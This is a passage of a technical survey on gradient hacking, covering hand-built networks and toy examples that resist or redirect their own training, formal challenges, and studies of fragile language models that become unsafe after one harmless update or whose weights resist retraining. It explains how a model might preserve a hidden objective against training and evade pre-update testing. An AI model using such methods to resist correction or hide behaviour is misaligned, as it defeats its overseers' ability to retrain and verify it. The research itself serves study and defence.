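This argument covers a single step, and a check might still work over several. Let θ be the weight that encodes the objective, and let the task loss have a slope of −1, so that training pushes θ upwards. The check adds a penalty of 50(θ − r)², where r is a stored copy of the original value. Both θ and r start at 0, where the penalty has no slope, so the first step moves θ as if there were no check. Once θ has moved, the penalty pushes it back. If r is fixed, θ settles at 0.01, where the two slopes cancel, so the check keeps the objective almost unchanged.

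If r is a trainable weight, the check only halves the speed at which θ changes, because the penalty pulls r towards θ as hard as it pulls θ towards r. At a learning rate of 0.001, an unprotected θ would reach 1 after 1,000 steps, while with the check θ and r both reach about 0.5. A harsher penalty doesn't help, since it only keeps the two numbers closer together. Shimi had seen that, in general, if a network keeps a copy of its objective for comparison, training favours changing both at once.

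### The EleutherAI design

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes the most detailed attempt, a design in which an enforcement mechanism spoils the honest subnetwork's output whenever the malicious subnetwork does badly at its own task. The design came from a discussion at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The malicious subnetwork has to get all its data from the trainers' inputs, but Gao didn't think this limitation would matter much for a large language model trained on the internet.

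A version with four trainable numbers shows what happens when training can change every part of the design. The network outputs h + k(m − t), where h is the honest answer, m is the malicious subnetwork's answer, t is the answer that subnetwork should give, and k is the enforcement strength. The trainers want an output of 3, and h is already 3. But m is 1 and t is 2, so with k = 1 the network outputs 2.

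Training could correct this by moving m towards t, as the design intends. It could also move t towards m, weaken k, or raise h to compensate. Gradient descent does all four at once. These are the results with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1:

| | h | k | m | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After one step | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.38 |
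| At convergence | 3.32 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 3 |

Learning stops once the output is correct, even though m still misses its target by more than 0.4. By then the target has moved as far as m has, the enforcement is weaker, and the honest part has developed an error that cancels the remaining distortion.

The honest part can do this so easily because there is only one example. If the distortion varied from example to example, no single adjustment to h would cancel it. With h held at 3, the outcome depends on whether m and t meet before k reaches zero. In the limit of very small steps, (m − t)² − 2k² stays constant. From the start shown in the table, m and t meet at 1.5, with k still at 0.71. If t starts at 3 instead, k falls to zero while m and t are still 1.41 apart, and the enforcement is permanently lost.

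With strong enforcement and an easy enough second task, m learns to match its target before the mechanism fades. But the target also moves towards m, so m hasn't learned the task the designer specified. The equivalent in a full network is the drift Gao expected towards a trivial task.

### The Larsen and Kwa challenge

In March 2023, Larsen and Kwa stated the problem formally. Their network f(x, θ) takes its own weights θ as input alongside the data x. This requires weight sharing, the use of one trainable number in several places, because otherwise each weight that the network reads would need another weight to receive it. Training minimizes the mean squared error on a fixed dataset D by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small:

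θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)).

Training must return the network to a chosen set of weights θ_g from every starting point within some distance of θ_g, even though other weights give a lower loss. At each of these starting points, the network must also compute its own gradient ∇L, meaning that some set of its activations (the numbers its units output) equals ∇L when averaged over the dataset.

Larsen and Kwa wanted to capture the idea that a gradient hacker has a target and chooses its outputs so that the gradient moves the network toward it. The conditions don't fully capture this, because they require the network to compute the gradient but not to use it.

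John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed exploiting this gap by choosing a network and dataset with an inferior local minimum, then adding a layer that estimates the gradient and has no connection to the output. A commenter objected that the weights in this layer could take any values without changing the loss, so if training started with slightly different ones, it would never bring them back to θ_g. Wentworth replied that one could hard-code the weights.

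One trainable weight, a, is then arguably enough to satisfy every condition in the challenge. Suppose the network outputs a³ − 3a + 3 for every input, and the target is 0. At a = 1 the output is 1, and training from any nearby value returns to a = 1, although a ≈ −2.1 would bring the loss to zero. A side circuit with fixed weights can compute the gradient, 6(a² − 1)(a³ − 3a + 3), from a alone. But the network isn't steering anything, because nothing uses the circuit's result.

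Larsen said the proposal felt like cheating and tightened the rules. The network had to be fully connected, and every entry in its weight matrices had to be able to take any value from −1 to 1. This rules out fixed weights and links the gradient circuit to the output. For squared error on one example, the slope for a weight is 2(ŷ − y) times the rate at which the output ŷ changes with that weight, so a circuit that computes the slope needs the right answer, y. Larsen argued that if a disturbance opens even a weak path from the circuit to the output, training will route y through it. The network will then learn to give the right answers instead of returning to θ_g.

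The objection is weaker against the conditions as written, which require only the average over the dataset to match the gradient. For a fixed dataset, this average depends on θ alone, so a circuit could compute it from the weights without representing, and therefore leaking, the answer to any particular example. Larsen and Kwa also suggested a harder variant in which the activations must match the gradient on each input, and this makes the leak unavoidable.

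Stephen Fowler, another commenter, thought the conditions were too strict to teach much about real gradient hackers. He expected a real model to have only clues about its weights, perhaps from watching how its behaviour changed, rather than a full list. He also thought the conditions should require training to return the network to the same function, not to the single point θ_g, and suspected that a real gradient hacker might preserve only some of its capabilities.

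Reparameterization supports his second complaint. In an ordinary ReLU network, multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves every output unchanged. If θ_g is a local minimum, so is the rescaled version, and training that starts there stays there. An ordinary ReLU network with a working unit therefore fails the convergence condition, no matter how well it preserves its behaviour. A network that takes its weights as inputs might avoid this problem, since rescaling changes those inputs. But, as Fowler feared, we would learn little from such a solution about models that don't take their weights as inputs.

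### The cost of computing one's own gradient

Shimi described a regress that a network would face if it used its gradient to choose its outputs. Computing the gradient lengthens the network's computation, which changes the gradient, so the network has to compute it again.

A network cannot backpropagate through every operation that affects its output and also use the result to choose that output. If there are T such operations, backpropagation takes at least T more. But if the network uses the result to choose its output, those extra operations also affect the output, so they must already be included in T. They would have to number at least T while making up only part of T, which is impossible.

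Shimi concluded that exact control of this kind was impossible. He accepted that a network can output its own weights, so self-reference is not the obstacle. The count of operations also assumes that the network runs backpropagation in full. A network might instead have a shortcut, as the all-zero network does because nearly all its slopes are zero whatever the data. Or it might only estimate its slopes, which need not take every operation.

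A network that uses an estimate must compare its current weights with a record of its earlier ones to tell whether training has moved it in the wrong direction. The right comparison changes after every step, so the record must change too. Shimi thought this would severely limit the directions in which a network could steer.

He also discussed a much less demanding scheme from two members of EleutherAI, in which the model computes no gradient. It works out the expected answer and estimates how training on that answer would change it. To avoid the change, it answers correctly, so that little or no update follows. To bring the change about, it answers as badly as it can. The weakness is again in the part that makes the choice, which acts near the end of the computation, and every deliberately wrong answer produces a gradient against it. Shimi expected the model to lose the ability within a few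 steps and answer correctly from then on.

### Millidge's five properties

Beren Millidge tried to explain these failures by how gradient descent works in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023). Three days later, the AI safety company Conjecture posted a slightly longer version on its site as *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). His argument covers supervised training on examples drawn independently from a fixed source. He accepted that a model whose outputs affect its later training data would have another way to shape its training.

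According to Millidge, gradient descent updates every weight at once, each according to its own slope. It moves in the steepest direction, keeps no record of earlier steps, ignores curvature, and calculates slopes for infinitely small changes. If one part of a network makes a second part give wrong outputs, training will damage the first part's internal workings, disrupt its inputs and weaken its connection to the second part. At the same time, it will make the second part less sensitive to the interference and reduce the second part's effect on the loss. The four-number network behaved much like this.

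Under plain gradient descent, every weight moves exactly according to its own slope. A part with a differentiable path to the loss can still escape updates, contrary to what Millidge infers, because the slope along that path can be zero, as saturated units and redundant signals show. The slope can also be too small to matter. If the two-weight network starts at a = 10 and b = 0.1 and learns to output 3 in very small steps, its output triples, but a rises only to 10.004, even though the network relies on it. Preserving a weight doesn't necessarily preserve the network's behaviour, however. Here training changed the outgoing connection instead, which Millidge's account also covers.

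Millidge's argument has a wider gap, because it concerns a part that makes the outputs worse. Training doesn't push against a part that improves them. A deceptively aligned model, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, scores well in training, so its goal may add no loss for gradient descent to reduce and might survive without gradient hacking. Millidge's argument applies when the model must lower its score to protect itself.

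The steepest direction is steepest only for infinitely small steps, and reparameterization changes it. Adam and similar optimizers rescale the slopes, so they follow a different direction. Millidge's contrast between gradient descent and weaker methods is still valid. A genetic algorithm may keep any change that lowers the loss, so a harmful part can survive if it is attached to a useful one. Gradient descent can improve the useful part and weaken the harmful one in the same step.

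Plain SGD keeps no record of past losses, so a network can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. Many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, but these don't record any such trade. Each training step still begins where the last one ended, so a brief early influence can determine which minimum training eventually reaches, and that is enough for Ngo's looser definition.

Millidge's claims about curvature and infinitely small changes are the least secure. He argues that a network can't use a cliff or a tripwire to protect itself from gradient descent, because the slopes don't reflect it, so gradient descent will set off the tripwire and then optimize away the consequences. Gradient descent does set off the tripwire, but a real step has a finite size and can land beyond the cliff, and the next update depends on the slopes there. Curvature that has no effect on one step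 can therefore change the slope used for the next. In the check with a fixed reference, the first step set off the penalty, which then held θ within about 0.01 of its original value. The protection failed when the reference was trainable, so the strength of Millidge's case comes much more from the fact that training updates everything than from gradient descent's failure to account for curvature.

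None of the five properties determines how long it takes to remove a gradient hacker. Millidge conceded that one in a flat, poorly conditioned region, where gradient descent makes very slow progress, might last for an entire training run. Surviving to the end is easier if developers stop training early. He expected that optimizers that correct for curvature would remove this protection.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give reason to doubt that such optimizers would be enough. They enlarge some of a model's weight matrices and add layers that cancel the effect on its outputs. The loss then curves so sharply that only tiny learning rates are stable. They prove that this slows gradient descent and find that it also slows optimizers that use curvature. However, the protection slows learning on any data. They also prove that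 someone who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model in proportion to its size.

Millidge listed several other ways practice departs from his ideal. Engineers often clip gradients, or limit their size, so a very large weight could take many steps to change much. If they clip by shrinking the whole gradient, the other weights also change more slowly. Some architectures contain stop-gradients or functions with jumps. Engineers can look for all of these, since they know where the jumps are and can record which gradients they clip. They can also estimate the curvature.

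He thought small batches would be harder to monitor. A network might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that their effects on a protected part cancel. Most networks process each example separately, so this is hard to arrange for a particular batch, but more plausible on average over the whole dataset. However, the slopes of the loss on different examples also cancel on average at every ordinary minimum, so cancellation alone wouldn't reveal a gradient hacker.

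### Nobody has built one, but nobody has ruled one out

Millidge said that he had spent a reasonable amount of time failing to build toy gradient hackers by hand, and that this might only show a lack of creativity. Shimi was tentatively convinced that gradient hacking was very hard, but did not claim to have shown it impossible. Their failures, and that of the EleutherAI group, are decent evidence that a person can't easily write down a complete example, but weak evidence that none exists, because training can produce networks that nobody can write by hand, such as good language models.

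Any proof of impossibility would have to specify which parts of the network training can change. If some parts are fixed, simple counterexamples exist, such as the check with a fixed reference. *A toy model of gradient hacking* describes another, in which SGD moves toward the worse of two submodels because that submodel's loss depends on its share in the mixture. A commenter pointed out that this example assumes training adjusts only the shares and not the submodel's internals.

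The existing proofs for networks in which every part is trainable cover only special cases. Gao's chain-rule argument applies to smooth combinations of identical copies, and the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on thresholded outputs. Neither establishes whether a smooth, fully trainable network could keep a working objective unchanged while the rest of the network learned.

As of 2026, there seems to be no accepted solution to Larsen and Kwa's challenge and no proof that one is impossible. Rosati and colleagues cite results suggesting that bad local minima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find. That would make a search less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't rule out that such minima exist. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* similarly argues that weights that resist supervised fine-tuning either don't exist or can't be found with current methods,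 and that a proof that they don't exist is unlikely.

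## Hand-built networks that redirect updates instead of blocking them

A network can also influence its training without blocking any gradient steps. Its weights determine how each step changes its outputs, including on inputs missing from the training data. These networks are easier to build than ones that protect a working part from change, and researchers have proved several strong theorems about them. The basic tool is reparameterization, which changes the weights without changing the outputs.

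### Equal outputs, unequal steps

The earlier two-weight example showed that networks with equal outputs can take unequal steps. Setting the target to 0 shows how far a designer can exploit this. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, with x = 1 and half the squared error as the loss. One network starts with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and the other with (10, 0.1), so both initially output 1.

At a learning rate of 0.01, both weights of the first network fall to 0.99, and its output falls to 0.98. In the second network, w₁ hardly moves, but w₂ drops from 0.1 to exactly 0, so the output is 0 and the network has learned the task in one step. At a learning rate of 0.03, the first network's output falls to 0.94. The second network's output goes to about −2, twice as far from the target as at the start.

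For any weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the output after one step on this example is

1 − η(w₁² + w₂²) + η².

The sum of squares can be as large as a designer likes, but it can't be less than 2. A designer who knows the learning rate η can therefore choose weights that produce any new output up to (1 − η)², but none above that. The balanced network learns slowest. With one hidden unit, reparameterization can change how far the first step goes, but it can't make the step go the wrong way.

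Further training also undoes the effect. At a learning rate of 0.03, the second network's output swings between positive and negative values and reaches about 28 on the sixth step. The swings shrink w₁ to about 3 by the eighth step, after which the output settles towards 0.

### A weight that decides what else the network learns

With two hidden units, a designer can also control the direction of the change, and can do so on an input that the trainers aren't using. Start with a linear network whose first layer passes on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. The next layer multiplies them by p and q, so the output is px₁ + qx₂. Now replace the first layer with the matrix

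A = [[1, c], [0, 1]]

and multiply the next layer by the inverse of A. The hidden units then compute x₁ + cx₂ and x₂, and their outgoing weights are p and q − cp. The output is

p(x₁ + cx₂) + (q − cp)x₂ = px₁ + qx₂,

so c cancels and nobody can detect it by looking at outputs.

Suppose the trainers take one gradient step on the input (1, 0). Let r be the residual, meaning the output minus the wanted output. The hidden units output 1 and 0, so only the first outgoing weight changes, from p to p − ηr. In the first layer, only the weights that multiply x₁ change, because x₂ is 0. The weight c multiplies x₂, so it stays as it was. On the input (0, 1) the hidden units therefore still output c and 1, and the network outputs

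c(p − ηr) + (q − cp) = q − ηrc.

The step has changed the output on (0, 1) by −ηrc, although no output depended on c beforehand.

For example, suppose p = 0, q = 1, the wanted output on (1, 0) is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The residual is then −1.

| c | Output on (1, 0), before and after | Output on (0, 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 |
| 10 | 0 and 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
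| −20 | 0 and 0.2 | 1 and −1 |

All three networks make the same progress on the training example, but c determines how the output changes on other inputs. Because p starts at 0, the first hidden unit has no influence on the output until training on (1, 0) connects it. More training on the same example makes the effect on other inputs larger. With c = 10, the output on (0, 1) ends at about 5.65 in the limit of very small steps.

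Changing the optimizer doesn't necessarily help. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero slope by about the learning rate, which gives the same table in this example. Adding (0, 1) to the training data would help, because later steps would correct the output there.

The effect on the training example isn't always so well hidden. If p = 1, q = 0 and c = 10, the second outgoing weight has to be −10 to cancel c. One training step on (1, 0) with a target of 0 then changes the output there from 1 to −9.19, which a trainer would notice.

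### A theorem about forbidden outputs

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a general theorem based on this kind of reparameterization. They start from a list of forbidden input–output pairs, such as a question about making a bomb paired with usable instructions. They call a model aligned if it produces none of these pairs, and robustly aligned for a given update dataset if it still produces none after one gradient step on that data.

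The theorem holds for any forbidden pair and any update dataset, apart from some degenerate cases. If a robustly aligned network exists, so does another with the same outputs that produces the forbidden pair after one update step. The update data can be harmless and unrelated to the pair. So no amount of querying before an update can certify how a model will behave after it.

The proof uses two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, at the end of a network. Bakman and colleagues replace them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ for some invertible matrix A. Let x̄ be the sum of the update inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it, and let M = AᵀA. After one step, the output on another input x₀ is

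f(x₀) − η(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂M⁻¹W₂ᵀ − ηx̄ᵀW₁ᵀMW₁x₀ + η²f(x̄)(x̄ᵀx₀).

Only the two middle terms depend on A. In the example with two hidden units, x̄ is (r, 0) and x₀ is (0, 1), so x̄ᵀx₀ is zero and the only change left is −ηrc. This example violates the published requirement that x̄ᵀx₀ be nonzero, but the formula still holds for it.

The proof stretches M along a single direction to reach a forbidden output. Enough stretching makes the third term as large as needed, and the direction determines its sign. The output changes continuously with the amount of stretching, so some amount gives exactly the forbidden value. Both signs are available only if W₁x̄ and W₁x₀ lie along different lines, which is impossible with one hidden unit. This is why reparameterizing the first example could push the output only one way.

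A second theorem covers several forbidden pairs at once. The number of pairs that one step can bring out grows linearly with the number of hidden units, so it has no upper limit if the network can be arbitrarily large.

The proof assumes squared error and an update that changes only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues expect it to extend to other losses. The more important restriction is that the designer calculates A for a particular step size and update dataset, so other data would give a different x̄ and a different result. The theorem also guarantees the output only on the chosen inputs, and a matrix that greatly stretches one direction may disturb the output on many other inputs.

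The definition of robustness is strict because it requires the model to stay aligned at every step size. Even the balanced network with weights 1 and 1 would fail if 4 were a forbidden output, since a learning rate of 3 takes its output from 1 to 4. But the theorem doesn't depend on such extreme steps, because the proof shows that the designer can choose a suitable A for each given step size.

Outputs and gradients can also come from different parts of a network that performs a practical task. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a small second network into text classifiers built on the language model BERT. The merged models gave the same answers as the originals 99 per cent of the time on one task and 98 per cent on another, but the second network dominated their gradients. In the sentiment classifier, the share of sentences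 in which the first word had the largest gradient score rose from about 8 per cent to over 99 per cent. These were gradients with respect to the input words, which people use to explain a model's decisions, so the experiment is only an analogy for training.

### Language models that change after one update

Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared each model's behaviour before and after one gradient step on harmless data. They tested how often the model responded safely to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, how accurately it answered trivia questions, and whether it revealed facts about invented authors that it was supposed to have forgotten.

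These are the fragile models' scores, in per cent, at a step size of 0.0001. In each cell, Llama comes first and Mistral second.

| Data used for the step | Safe responses | Correct trivia answers | Forgotten facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 95.4 and 94.8 | 54.9 and 61.4 | 0 and 0 |
| Alpaca, the 32 examples used to make the models fragile | 8.5 and 4.4 | 6.2 and 12.6 | 100 and 100 |
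| Alpaca, other examples | 9.4 and 23.2 | 8.1 and 14.1 | 100 and 100 |
| Dolly | 22.3 and 8.0 | 52.6 and 18.5 | 100 and 17.5 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 and 85.3 | 54.9 and 52.8 | 0 and 0 |

Alpaca and Dolly are collections of general instructions with answers, while GSM8K consists of math problems. The effect carried over to new Alpaca examples and partly to Dolly, but mostly failed with GSM8K. None of the unmodified models' scores moved by more than seven percentage points after any of these updates.

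Which data can set off the effect depends partly on the step size. An update on GSM8K did set it off in a fragile Llama made for steps of 0.001. A second model rated the harmfulness of the fragile Llama's AdvBench responses from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.0 to 4.9. The unmodified Llama stayed at about 1.1 under the same update.

The attempt to make fragile models failed at a step size of 0.00001. The Llama version was visibly unsafe even before the update, giving safe responses to only 54 per cent of the AdvBench requests, and the update hardly changed that figure, which fell to 53 per cent.

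To test the prediction about size, Bakman and colleagues hid random sequences of words in Llama. The model produced these sequences only after an update. They varied the number of trainable weights by using four sizes of LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning. The number of sequences they could hide rose roughly in proportion to the adapter's size.

The language models don't use the exact reparameterization from the theorem, so a fragile model's outputs differ somewhat from the original's, and thorough enough testing might distinguish the two. Bakman and colleagues argue that whoever makes the fragile model can train it to pass any fixed set of tests. They don't claim that such fragility commonly emerges in standard training.

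### One gradient step as a general learning procedure

Bakman's designer chooses an outcome for one known update. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that suitable starting weights can specify a different outcome for every possible training example. They studied MAML, a meta-learning method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. Rival methods give the training examples to a second network, which can compute anything from them. Finn and Levine wanted to know whether MAML is more limited because it leaves the update to ordinary gradient descent.

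Let (x, y) be a training input and its label, and let x* be a later input. Finn and Levine found that, in principle, for any continuous function of x, y and x*, there is a deep ReLU network whose output on x* approximates that function after one gradient step on (x, y). The function need not be what the trainers intended. It could ignore the label or give the opposite answer. They also note that their design can produce any result even when the gradient points in the wrong direction.

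Their network has three channels:

- The first channel carries a description of the input forward through the network.
- The second carries only zeros forward before the step, but the gradient carries information about the label back along it.
- The third is a single trainable number that starts at zero. The step moves it, and this makes the network describe later inputs in a different code, so that it can tell x* from x.

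The weights that link the first channel to the second start at zero. The gradient for a weight is its input times the error signal backpropagated to its output. For the linking weights, the input encodes x and the error signal depends on y, so the gradient step stores information about the training example in them. When the network then receives x*, these weights send a nonzero signal into the second channel, from which the network can recover x, y and x*.

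A switch near the output then selects between two branches. While the second channel carries zeros, the switch selects a branch that outputs zero but lets the gradient through. Once the channel carries nonzero values, the switch selects the other branch, which reads the signal and computes the chosen answer.

The gradient step leaves the controlling parts almost unchanged. The first branch gives the first channel a weight of zero, so no gradient returns to the part that describes the input. The second branch is switched off during the step, so its gradient is close to zero. The switch also gets almost no gradient, because both branches output zero at that moment and choosing between them makes no difference. These gradients are not exactly zero because a network of this kind can only approximate a perfect switch.

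The protection is designed for one training step. That step turns on the second branch, so another step could change it. The step can use several training examples, but they must all be in the same batch. Before the step, the network outputs zero for every input, so it has no working behaviour to preserve. It is a poor model of a network that already has a goal and keeps it, though it is a strong example of one that determines what it will become.

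The network is also enormous, because the proof divides the possible inputs into small cells and gives every pair of cells, one for x and one for x*, its own layer. If the input is a single number divided into 100 cells, the network needs 10,000 layers, each wide enough to hold 10,000 copies of the label. With two input numbers, it needs 100 million layers. Finn and Levine call their proof "simple, though inefficient" and think a much simpler network would be enough if the gradient pointed towards improvement.

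The proof also assumes that the learning rate is small enough to ignore terms in its square, and that the label can be recovered from the gradient. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meet the second condition, but absolute error doesn't, because its slope depends only on whether the output is too high or too low.

Finn and Levine found that depth helps in networks of realistic size. They meta-trained networks with about 40,000 weights to learn cubic polynomials from a single gradient step, and networks with more hidden layers did better. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as inputs needed only one hidden layer.

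### A network that runs its own learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, built a network that keeps control of its learning over many steps. They proved that SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from the right weights and uses one example at a time. "Efficient" means that the running time and the number of examples grow no faster than some power of the input's length. Calculating the starting weights takes time within the same limit, and the weights don't depend on which function the network will learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) contains an earlier version of the claim.

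The network contains a memory and a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with one unit for each gate. Every unit in the network uses an activation function that equals x³ between −1 and 1, stays at −2 below −1.5 and at 2 above 1.5, and rises smoothly between these ranges.

A gate's output is always −2 or 2, which stand for 0 and 1. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, so the total is 2 if both inputs stand for 1, and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function is exactly flat at all these totals. The gate still outputs the correct value, but its weights receive no gradient, and no gradient passes back through it to earlier units. The saturated sigmoid described earlier works in a similar way. Abbe and Sandon chain these gates into a circuit that can carry out any efficient computation and that SGD never changes.

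The memory stores each bit as the sign of a weight. The circuit uses two control units to open or close the routes by which a gradient can reach that weight. On a closed route, the total input to one of the units is exactly zero, where x³ and its derivative are both zero, so no gradient passes through. If a route is open and the network's answer is wrong, the gradient for the weight w is 2w/η, where η is the learning rate. One step therefore takes w to w − 2w = −w, which flips the bit.

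If the network's answer is right, the loss has zero slope and the memory can't change. To get around this, the network guesses the label at random during its learning phase, using random bits supplied as extra inputs. The circuit prepares to store what the network should learn if the guess is correct, and the network then outputs the opposite of the guess. The gradient step writes to the memory only when the guess is correct, because that is when the output is wrong. The network therefore learns from about half the examples and needs about twice as many as the algorithm it imitates. Once it has learned enough, it starts giving its best answers.

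Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with parity functions. Each input is a list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at certain hidden positions. The network stores labelled examples until it can work out the label of any new input from the stored ones. On average this takes about 2n examples.

The method closely resembles the EleutherAI scheme of deliberately answering badly to cause an update. Shimi expected training to destroy the part that chooses when to answer badly, but in Abbe and Sandon's network the corresponding part is a circuit of flat units, so the gradient never reaches it.

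The network could also be designed to keep giving a wrong answer despite training. Its output is the sum of small contributions from the open routes, so the same number of routes has to be open at every step. Open routes that aren't needed to change the memory lead to spare bits that the circuit never reads. The designer may choose any efficiently computable rule for what to store, including one that stores nothing after certain mistakes. On those mistakes, each training step would flip some spare bits without changing the network's behaviour. Abbe and Sandon don't discuss this use, but their construction allows it.

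This design has much of what the informal attempts to build a gradient hacker lacked. The activation function is smooth, training can change any weight that has a gradient, and the protected circuit controls the network's answers while the rest of the network learns. The network itself also selects answers according to the updates they will cause, unlike Bakman's reparameterized layers. But a designer wrote the selection rule, and whether the network has anything like a goal depends on the algorithm it imitates.

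The result depends heavily on the architecture. The flat regions are part of the activation function, so training can't remove them by changing weights. The wiring is also sparse, and the proof requires that almost no connections lead into the memory from outside. Larsen and Kwa's tightened rules require a fully connected network, which would have those connections. The hand-built network wouldn't meet their other main condition either, because flat units have no gradient to bring a disturbed weight back.

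The network is also far too large to build. Each memory unit cubes a small signal several times, so it contributes very little to the output, and the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ units to produce an output of 1. Abbe and Sandon call this "impractically large" and say that replacing x³ with a lower power, 11/9, would reduce the minimum to around 1,000 units.

Several ordinary changes to training would break the memory or the circuit:

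- If an engineer halves the learning rate, a step that should take w to −w takes it to 0 and erases the bit.
- A batch of two examples has the same effect if only one of them calls for the bit to flip, because averaging halves the gradient.
- Weight decay moves the gates out of their flat regions once their incoming weights have shrunk by more than a quarter.

The construction tolerates small errors. In a second theorem, Abbe and Sandon add noise to every weight at every step and show that the network still learns if the noise is small enough. Longer inputs and longer training runs require smaller noise.

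The result doesn't extend to large batches. Abbe and Sandon prove that if the batches are large enough and the updates contain even a tiny amount of noise, no starting weights let a network of reasonable size learn parity functions in a reasonable number of steps. Averaging over many examples mixes the details that the network would need to store. Large batches limit what the network can learn, but they don't expose the circuit to gradient updates, since the average of many zero gradients is still zero.

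Such a program can also be put in the training data. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) proved that gradient descent can carry out any computation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even when it trains a support vector machine, a much simpler model than a deep network, from weights of zero. The proof uses a chosen sequence of training examples, repeated in the same order, so that each update performs a small part of the computation. The starting weights contribute nothing, so whoever chooses the data controls the whole computation.

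## Starting weights found by meta-learning that resist retraining

The people who built the networks described so far had to work out the weights themselves. Meta-learning can find weights that respond to training in a chosen way, even if nobody knows beforehand what those weights should be. An inner loop trains the network as usual, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights based on the result. Researchers have used this method to look for weights that resist retraining, first in a small network that outputs a constant and later in language models, where the aim is to stop people from removing safeguards.

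### Differentiating through training

The outer loop needs to know how a small change in each starting weight would affect the network that comes out of the inner loop. Where the loss is smooth, a gradient step is itself a differentiable calculation, so the chain rule applies to it just as it applies to a layer of a network. Let L be the loss in the inner loop. One step takes the starting weights θ to

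θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ).

The outer loop then measures a second loss, M, at θ′. Moving the starting weights by a small amount δ affects θ′ in two ways. It shifts the point where the step begins by δ, and it changes the gradient at that point by Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which gives the rate at which each slope changes with each weight. So θ′ moves by (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Since H is symmetric, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the starting weights is

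(I − ηH)∇M(θ′).

Each further inner step adds another factor of I − ηH, with H computed at the weights where that step begins.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine used this gradient in MAML in 2017. Including the ηH term takes a lot of computation in a large network, so a common shortcut, the first-order approximation, drops it and uses ∇M(θ′) alone. This assumes that training would change the weights by the same amount wherever it started. The omission is serious for resistance to training, because the aim is to find starting weights that training changes less, or to less effect.

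The two-weight network shows the difference. Its output for an input of 1 is ab. Suppose the inner loop trains the output towards 3, while the outer loop wants it to be 1 after one inner step, so that M = ½(ab − 1)². From a = 2 and b = 0.5, an inner step at a learning rate of 0.1 leads to 2.1 and 0.9, and the output rises from 1 to 1.89. At these new weights the slopes of M are 0.80 for a and 1.87 for b, and the first-order approximation stops there. The exact calculation uses the Hessian at the starting weights, H = [[0.25, −1], [−1, 4]], and gives

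[[0.975, 0.1], [0.1, 0.6]] × (0.80, 1.87) = (0.97, 1.20).

The slope for a is larger than before because lowering a also reduces the update to b. The slope for b is smaller because lowering b increases the inner error, so training then raises b by more.

If the outer loop uses the exact slopes and a learning rate of 0.1, the output after the inner step falls from 1.89 to 1.62, then to 1.42, and eventually to 1. By then, the starting output has dropped from 1 to about 0.18, so the inner step still raises the output by 0.82, only slightly less than the original 0.89. The outer loop has found a starting point from which training produces the right output, but that starting point doesn't resist training. Finding one that does requires also scoring the network before the inner loop begins.

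### A network that kept outputting a constant

In 2021, Pope used meta-learning to look for starting weights that would make a network output 1 for every input x, even after the network was trained to output sin x. His outer loss measured how far the output was from 1 both before and after this inner training.

The network had layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, with batch normalization. Each inner run took between 70 and 120 SGD steps at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of 1,024 examples, with absolute error as the loss. The outer loop also used SGD and ran for 100,000 cycles. Its losses were erratic and sometimes jumped into the hundreds of thousands. Long products of I − ηH may have contributed to this. If ηH equals 3 in some direction, each inner step multiplies the outer gradient in that direction by −2, and 70 steps multiply it by about 10²¹. Pope later found that lowering the outer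 learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 helped.

The network's output began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps when training started from ordinary random weights. When it started from the meta-learned weights, the output stayed flat throughout retraining, though its height drifted from about 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps. Pope attributed the drift to the output layer's bias, which nothing protected. The size of the drift fits this explanation. When a constant output lies above all the targets, the slope of the absolute error with respect to the bias is exactly 1, so 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 lower the output by 0.7. The outer loop had compensated for the drift by starting the output too high, much as it started too low in the two-weight example.

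The rest of the network was harder to explain. Pope noticed that some weights had grown to over 100,000 and concluded that the inner steps were too small to make any difference to them. Hubinger replied that 70 steps was not many, and asked what would happen after 700, 7,000 or 70,000, or with other training settings. Pope then retrained the network in several ways:

- He trained it for 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher.
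- He used resilient backpropagation, an optimizer that ignores the size of each slope and uses only its sign.
- He added a penalty on large weights, which brought them back to roughly normal values.

The network didn't learn the sine function in any of these tests, so he decided that the large weights were incidental.

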